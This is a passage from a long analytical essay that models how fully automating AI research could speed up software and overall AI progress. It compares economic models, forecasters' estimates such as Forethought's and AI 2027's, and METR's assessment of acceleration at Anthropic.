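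This figure is close to the threefold estimate from the argument about sleep, but it compares two growth rates, the faster of which lasts as long as compute keeps growing at the assumed rate. The calculator has no input for how many hours agents work or how many there are at the start. Longer hours affect only how quickly the company reaches the faster rate. The table shows the pace of software progress in the same example, relative to a pace of 1 before automation, assuming that extra research does not duplicate other work.

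| Time since automation | Labour unchanged at first | Labour triples at once | Labour rises a hundredfold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Long run | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If agents only matched the work of the staff they replaced, progress would take about a year to double in speed. Most of that increase would come sooner if the agents worked non-stop. With a hundredfold jump in labour, progress would start well above its long-run pace and then slow down, but it would stay above the old pace instead of returning to it, as it would without feedback.

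Feedback also increases the one-time gain from tripled labour. In this example, a company whose agents never stop would eventually have software 5.2 times as efficient as that of a company whose agents work eight hours a day. Without feedback, tripled labour would make software only 1.9 times as efficient. At the new pace, however, the slower company would reach the same level in less than five months.

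### Fast progress without an explosion

Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with the point that automation would speed up AI progress even without a software intelligence explosion. Greenblatt argues that a company would suddenly have far more labour, working much faster, than its human staff could supply. He also argues that each later addition of compute would help more than it does now, because it would run AI researchers as well as experiments. The calculator covers only this second, lasting effect, so the early jump from the extra labour would come on top of it.

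In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with the same total compute as a real one, but with fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make far more.

This does not follow if labour is a poor substitute for compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a company with a hundredth of the labour would progress at 2% of the normal pace, but one with a hundred times the labour would progress only twice as fast as normal. With an elasticity of 1, they would progress at a tenth of the normal pace and ten times the normal pace, respectively. The argument therefore holds only if the benefit of extra labour does not level off just above today's staffing.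 Levelling off there would be a coincidence, but not a very unlikely one, because companies consider their supply of chips when deciding how many people to hire.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more detailed forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes that model as having two phases. AI first automates coding. Later it also surpasses people in research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, and this speeds up research further.

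In one run of the model that narrowly misses an explosion, the year after full automation brings a little over two years' worth of progress. Over that year, the factor by which AI accelerates software research rises from 24 to 270. Progress speeds up by much less than those factors because improvements become harder to find and experiments still need compute. The model may understate the speed-up because it includes little of the benefit of AI's speed and numbers outside coding. Its result is close to Davidson's 2.1 for overall progress, but the two models share much of their theory, so their agreement is weak evidence.

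Progress could be fast for a while even with no new chips. Forethought considers a case in which returns to research are 0.7, below the threshold, and software efficiency takes one month to double once full automation arrives. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, which Forethought judges roughly comparable to what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together.

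### Evidence on the threshold

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought lists central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. The plausible range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing quickly.

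The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite are also uncertain. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and another runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Using the averages of the central estimates, they calculate that after full automation each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

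These averages include a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, reaching ten times today's pace would take almost two years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump that millions of automated researchers might bring.

A bigger problem is that the estimates credit people with progress that partly came from faster computers. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, so their figure should correspond to α × r. But if compute grew as fast as the number of researchers and mattered equally, labour would account for only half the progress. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold, and the feedback factor would be between 2.5 and 20. If compute grew faster than the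 workforce, as it has at AI companies, labour's share would be even smaller. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and including them would raise r.

#### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The feedback factor contains α because better software gives a company more agents but no more chips for experiments. Forethought points out that better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If the compute needed per experiment fell in proportion to gains in software efficiency, better software would allow more experiments as well as more agents, and the threshold for an explosion would be r = 1 instead of α × r = 1. An r of 1.2, which gives a steady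 boost in the earlier example, would then be enough for an explosion.

Chan and colleagues note, however, that the same efficiency gains are also used to train more advanced models. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, each experiment would need as much computing power as before.

A low elasticity would also weaken the loop as it runs. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, α stays the same as agents are added, but with an elasticity below 1, it falls as labour becomes more abundant. If α starts at 0.5 and labour grows a hundredfold on the same chips, α falls to 0.28 with an elasticity of 0.83 and to 0.01 with an elasticity of 0.5. With an r of 1.2, the feedback factor would drop from 2.5 to 1.5 in the first case and to about 1 in the second. One objection that Forethought considers uses an elasticity of about 0.7, which would cap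 software progress at roughly six times today's pace.

#### More agents or better ones

Most of these models treat a twofold gain in efficiency and an equivalent gain in capability as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, which lets the same chips supply more research labour, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.

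An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company has more and more agents waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli uses the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1. Returns for efficiency are only 1.07. An explosion occurs in 49% of the model's simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them.

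The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. When Tadepalli ranks the simulations by that rate, an explosion occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If experiments carried half the weight in research, the efficiency estimate would fall to about 0.54, and the loop would roughly double the pace of progress but not make it accelerate.

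#### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop before full automation, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, based on reported gains among AI engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched, and that this figure has been rising.

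If the loop's strength is proportional to this gain, it is now about 0.6 of the threshold, which corresponds to a feedback factor of 2.5. The effect would take years to build up, but today's pace may already include some of it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls. For example, AI might become very good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has made that gain, further acceleration would have to come from parts of the software that AI improves more slowly.

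#### The time each round takes

The equations treat feedback as continuous, but a new model can help with research only after someone has built it. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, and capability could in principle rise without limit. If no generation can take less than a month, only six fit into those four years, and each later year adds at most twelve more. Progress could still accelerate, but capability could not become infinite by any particular date.

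Training time matters for the forecast of a tenfold pace because, by the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles in about 15 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Most of the later gains would have to come from changes that don't require a full training run, such as further training of an existing model or better tools around it. Forethought also expects companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so it thinks training time would delay an explosion more than prevent it.

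### If computing power grows more slowly

All of the steady boosts assume that compute keeps growing, and automation might help it grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider an economy in which AI also contributes to other kinds of research, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. That loop depends on factories, power plants and investment, so it would take longer to build up than one that needs only better software.

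Compute growth may have slowed by the time AI research is fully automated, because companies run short of capital or electricity. The table shows how this would affect the example that gave a 3.3-fold speed-up, in which r is 1.2, α is 0.5 and the human staff would have doubled every year. It gives the long-run number of doublings of software efficiency per year.

| Yearly growth of compute | With human researchers | With automated research | Speed-up |
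|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.4-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | None |

Slower compute growth slows progress with or without automation, but it slows automated research more, because both the experiments and the workforce depend on chips. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, fully automated research would eventually improve software more slowly than human researchers do in the first row. With no growth in compute, progress below the threshold would eventually slow toward zero, although it could still be very fast in the first years after automation.

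*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that software progress depends only on experiments, which amounts to setting α to zero. Under this assumption, automating the researchers would not speed up progress, and halving the growth rate of compute for experiments would eventually halve the growth rate of software.

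## What forecasters and researchers expect from full automation

The threefold estimate assumes that each researcher is replaced by one agent that works at a human pace for three times as many hours. Forecasters who study full automation usually assume a much larger and faster workforce, so most of their estimates are well above threefold.

### Thirty copies of each employee

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee. Each copy was as skilled as the original and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labour. The copies used none of the company's normal computing power, which kept growing at its recent rate. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the five thought overall progress might be between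 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty. The geometric mean of their answers was about 5.

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for computing power, so extra labour would not help enormously. Another was more hopeful, predicting that a change as large as the transformer would probably come within three to ten years and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work behind such changes.

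They also disagreed about how much better experiments could get. One argued that people already choose experiments well and noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve on their choices. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value and the copies might find more of these.

The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Multiplying those answers together gave a mean speed-up of 14 times instead of 5. Some of these gains probably overlap. For example, if agents never start a badly designed experiment, they cannot also save computing power by stopping it early.

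Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Agents could do little research at the time of the interviews, so none of the five had experienced anything like the scenario.

### Imagining a company with less

Another approach is to ask how much a shortage would slow research and infer from this how much a surplus would speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this approach in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, they would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore wanted to know how well researchers work when computing power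 is scarce.

Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their computing power. They lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on large experiments, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times the speed at 22% effectiveness makes software progress about 7 times as fast. Without the adjustment from 60% to 40%, it would be about 14 times as fast.

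By the same method, agents that never sleep would make software progress 1.9 times as fast. Tripling the hours leaves a third as much computing power for each hour of work, and at the adjusted rate, each hour would be about 65% as productive. The result is close to the 1.73 from the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights.

Greenblatt and Lifland quantify their comparison with a smaller, slower company. Their three imaginary companies use the same total computing, measured in years of running time on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips.

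| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

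AutomatedCorp represents a company whose agents work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp speeds up progress at least as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, full automation makes software progress at least 10 times as fast. Their best guess is 20 times. They give SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff, because each extra worker adds less in a larger team.

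The fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock. Without it, the agents would be about 17 times as fast as people. Multiplying the estimate of 10 or 20 by three would therefore count that gain twice.

One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no idea how to use them, because today's methods are adapted to today's ratio of labour to computing. A field that had always been short of people would have automated much more of its experimentation, and its largest training runs might finish in a day. SlowCorp therefore has two handicaps, unsuitable methods and too little labour, and only the second would become an advantage for AutomatedCorp. A fairer comparison would use a company from a world that had always been short of researchers, but the commenter could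 not guess how fast such a company would be. This seems to me the most damaging of the several objections in the comments, because the comparison depends on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp.

Another commenter expected duplicated work to slow AutomatedCorp down. A thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, so the commenter thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied that even with a harsh penalty for duplication, 50 times as many workers would be worth a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the gain from the agents working faster.

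The longest exchange was about experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If these experiments limit progress, AutomatedCorp can run no more of them than NormalCorp. One commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, however many they ran. The reply was that an automated company could plan a smaller training run, perhaps 10^25 operations instead of 10^28, and run many more experiments close to that size. This would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would recover in about five months if it moved ten times as fast. The plan works only if the smaller model is large enough for the new methods to show their benefits.

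### Adding up separate gains

*AI 2027* gives a multiplier for each of four milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than it would if its researchers couldn't use any AI from after 2024. They assume the company adds little computing power in either case, so the multipliers measure software progress.

The first milestone is a superhuman coder. It writes and runs experiments as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its researchers on 5% of its computing power. People still decide which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, then estimate what this does for research as a whole:

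- a factor of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating computing power on the most important project;
- 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments;
- 1.2 to 2 from less waste, because agents catch bugs and watch runs overnight;
- 1.1 to 1.5 from experiments that test more at once;
- 0.8 to 1 for the blind spots that copies of one model share.

The first gain depends on how quickly a team can use its chips. Suppose a team has 20% of its company's computing power. Giving it the rest today might make its project only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the project might go five times as fast. Together the factors come to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

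The second milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, corresponds to full automation. It matches the best human researcher at both choosing and coding experiments, and has the same speed and number of copies as the first milestone. Adding up separate gains gave a multiplier of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, so they used two other methods. The first starts with the sevenfold gain from faster work and multiplies it by 3 for the extra copies, by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, and by roughly a half for the loss of variety, which gives 26. The second takes the mean answer of 5 from Forethought's interviews, doubles it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplies it by 2.5 for ability, which gives 24. They chose 25 as their estimate.

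The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight friends of the forecasters, all of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Only the first method includes a discount for the loss of variety. With the same discount, the second would give about 12.

The multipliers for the last two milestones are 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any person at AI research, and 2,000 for an artificial superintelligence, which is far better than any person at every mental task. These also come from the survey of eight, whose median answer was that a company would do research 6.25 times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Judgement about experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher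 as two such steps above the best person, which adds a factor of about 10. They then guess a further factor of 8 for superintelligence. Nobody has seen research at either level, so both figures extrapolate from differences between people to levels far beyond the human range.

A multiplier of 25 means that AI makes progress 25 times as fast as unaided people would on the same problems. Those problems will be harder than today's, so this is not the same as 25 times today's pace. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the forecast divides the time people would need for each step by the multiplier. Unaided people would take 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third, while AI would take about four months as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250.

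Lifland and his colleagues have since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model accounts for computing power for experiments and gives a slower median path from superhuman coding to superintelligence, with a 38% chance of a path as fast as the old median. Lifland recalls in the interview that unlimited coding labour in the model makes software progress roughly 15 times as fast if research taste and computing power for experiments stay the same. In the CES formula with equal weights, a ceiling of 15 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, at which tripling labour would make software progress 1.67 times as fast.

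### A range of 2 to 32

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) is the most careful attempt to combine these methods. It uses the scenario from the interviews, with 30 copies running at 30 times human speed, and compares software progress with its pace from 2020 to 2024. The direct answers in the interviews imply progress 10 times as fast, while the separate sources of gain imply 28 times. The poll about scarce computing implies 21 times.

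They also use a Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour share of 0.5. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The 30 copies add less because they duplicate some of each other's work. With a λ of 0.6, they multiply progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Together, the two factors make software progress 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these results. They went lower to allow for the gains that weaker AI will already have brought, and they set the size of the reduction by judgement. If earlier AI had already made software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2024, a speed of 8 would be only 2.7 times the pace just before full automation.

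They then simulate what follows if better AI feeds back into research but no new chips are added. They put the chance of more than three years of overall progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. Because software supplied only half of past progress, three years of overall progress in their simulation requires six years of software progress.

The table puts the estimates on a common scale. Only the interviewees were asked about overall progress. The other overall figures are conversions that assume software supplies half of overall progress and training compute keeps growing at its old pace. The last two milestones have no overall figure, because by then people alone would be making software progress so slowly that software would no longer supply half of the total.

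| Estimate | Compared with | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that triple labour, equal weights | Same company with people | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Forethought, interviews | Pace before March 2024 | 3–39 | 2–20 |
| Forethought, combined estimate | Pace in 2020–2024 | 2–32, median 8 | 1.5–16.5, median 4.5 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | Future company with people | At least 10, best guess 20 | At least 5.5, best guess 10.5 |
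| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder | People without recent AI | 5 | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | People without recent AI | 25 | 13 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | People without recent AI | 250 | – |
| Artificial superintelligence | People without recent AI | 2,000 | – |
| AXRP, unlimited coding labour | Same research taste and compute | About 15 | About 8 |

### How scarce computing lowers the estimates

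These figures exceed the gain from longer hours because they also include the effects of more copies, faster thinking and, in some cases, greater ability. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, tripling hours would contribute a factor of 1.73 to the total of 15. The rest comes from assuming that a company can run a very large number of very fast agents and still have enough computing power to use their ideas.

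The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. A lower value would reduce the gain from this huge workforce far more than the gain from tripled hours. The next table changes only the elasticity, keeping the same scenario and equal weights. The 30 copies count as 7.7 times the labour, to allow for duplicated work, so total labour rises 231-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress, tripled hours | Software progress, 30 copies at 30 times the speed | Overall progress, 30 copies at 30 times the speed |
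|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 15 | 8.1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.6, the software estimate falls back to between 2 and 3, and with an elasticity of 0.7, the estimate for overall progress falls to the same range. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.84, near the bottom of the range Forethought considers most likely. If the elasticity is 1, the software estimate falls to 3 only with a labour share as low as 0.2, which is below the range Redwood Research finds plausible.

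The compute the agents use matters less. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp spends a fifth of its compute on running its agents. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, losing a fifth of the compute for experiments would lower a 15-fold speed-up to about 13-fold.

Better judgement could make up for a shortage of experiments, which longer hours cannot do. Lifland defines research taste so that an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiments. If the elasticity is 0.5 and each experiment becomes worth 2.5 times as much, the 231-fold rise in labour makes software progress five times as fast instead of twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection from Amdahl's law by arguing that a company that picks much better experiments can speed up even if each one takes as long to run as before. METR's simpler model leaves out research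 taste, so METR does not use it to forecast what happens after full automation.

Whether full automation brings a twofold or a twentyfold gain therefore depends largely on how much better AI becomes than people at choosing experiments.

### How likely forecasters think a threefold speed-up is

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. The people the study calls experts have experience of AI research or forecasting, and superforecasters have unusually good records in general forecasting tournaments.

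The study defined the acceleration as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year of earlier progress would then take four months. To compare two models, participants had to estimate how much more computing the older methods would need to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt those methods. A hypothetical panel would judge by economic value whether two models were equally good, because no single test works across such a wide range of abilities.

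This is much harder to reach than a threefold gain in hours. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing was unlikely. If computing keeps its old pace and supplies half of progress, software progress has to average five times its old pace for two years to get there. *AI 2027* gives a superhuman coder the same multiplier. In the earlier example, where labour triples in a one-time jump, overall progress would average only about 1.1 times its usual pace over the two years.

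The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training were the most likely to accelerate. The deadline probably lowered these figures, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the end of 2026. Someone could expect full automation to make progress ten times as fast and still give a low answer if they thought automation would probably come later.

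Participants then gave new probabilities, assuming AI had reached various levels of ability. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. Assuming success on a set of day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The groups differed more when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Expert participants then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

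The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. Both groups estimated the probabilities of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and of world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached general human-level ability. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

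## What has been measured inside AI companies

The forecasts of full automation concern companies that do not exist yet. The best evidence about a company that has automated only part of its research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's overall progress in improving its models was probably about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

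### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

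The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. From October 2025, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

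That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team therefore also used other evidence. Its members did not all agree, but most settled on about twice the earlier pace. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

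When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may understate Anthropic's progress.

The choice of baseline also makes the result less certain. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, its later pace would look faster than it was. But its researchers already had coding agents for part of that period, so the baseline includes some help from AI.

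*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a test can check, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest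 factor. If the 80% is right and the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else 0.18.

Outsiders cannot check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have shown directly how much software progress had sped up. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

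METR also disclosed that its criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### From faster progress back to labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software must account for the whole acceleration because growth in training compute has not sped up. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, it must now advance 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If software supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's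 share of it.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and compute, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour if compute is fixed. Software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The answer depends heavily on the labour share. The table gives the labour multiplier needed for each pace of software progress. If software supplies half of overall progress, the first column of results corresponds to METR's lower estimate, in which overall progress is 1.4 times as fast.

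| Labour share (α) | Software 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Cotra's range of 4 to 9 widens to between 2.7 and 39 across the labour shares that Redwood Research finds plausible. The benchmark estimate matters almost as much. With equal weights, the 1.4 that METR found across all developers requires only 3.2 times the labour, which is close to what non-stop agents would supply if they replaced people and worked just as well.

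Labour might also be a poor substitute for compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4.5 to 12 times the labour. An elasticity of 0.5 caps software progress at double its old pace, so overall progress could not double unless software supplied all of it. If the elasticity is that low, METR's result needs another explanation. The true acceleration may be smaller, Anthropic may have had more compute for experiments, or AI may have helped its researchers learn more from each experiment. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out extra compute for experiments, because the two are separate.

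Finally, Cotra argues that because research has diminishing returns and hiring adds human researchers at only about the old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at double its old pace. Cotra thinks the labour multiplier may need to be about 10 after several months of acceleration, though it could be substantially more or less.

This correction may be too small. In the earlier example, software efficiency normally doubles every six months and research input triples each year. A company that makes software progress twice as fast for six months gains one extra doubling, after which each further improvement takes 1.73 times as much research. To keep up that pace, it needs 3.46 times the usual research input, or 12 times the labour. At three times the normal pace, it would need 9 times the labour at the start and 81 times after six months. The pace at Anthropic may have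 risen gradually, which would reduce these figures, but a labour multiplier of 10 fits only the lower part of Cotra's range for software.

Cotra compares a tenfold multiplier to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that much serial acceleration however many people it hired.

### What staff say about their own speed

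Anthropic's employees gave a similar estimate. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The match is also less impressive because Cotra's figure is uncertain. A labour multiplier of 12 would make software progress 3.5 times as fast with equal weights, and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast if software supplies half of it. If the employees overestimated the multiplier threefold and it was really 4, overall progress would still be 1.5 times as fast. METR's benchmark data are compatible with both.

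The Slack polls probably overestimate the gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the same ratio applied to the Slack polls, working 12 times as fast would be equivalent to 5.6 to 8 times the labour. The gap between speed and value could well be larger at such a high speed, because people do the most useful tasks first.

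People also misjudge their speed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls an earlier trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Coding agents are much better now, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so the direction of the error may have changed. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was of little use for judging risk, citing its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

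Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out how much of it was real. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI did not speed up anything else, then

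labour multiplier = (growth in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding much faster to produce eight times the output. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time on coding, and a smaller gain in speed would be enough.

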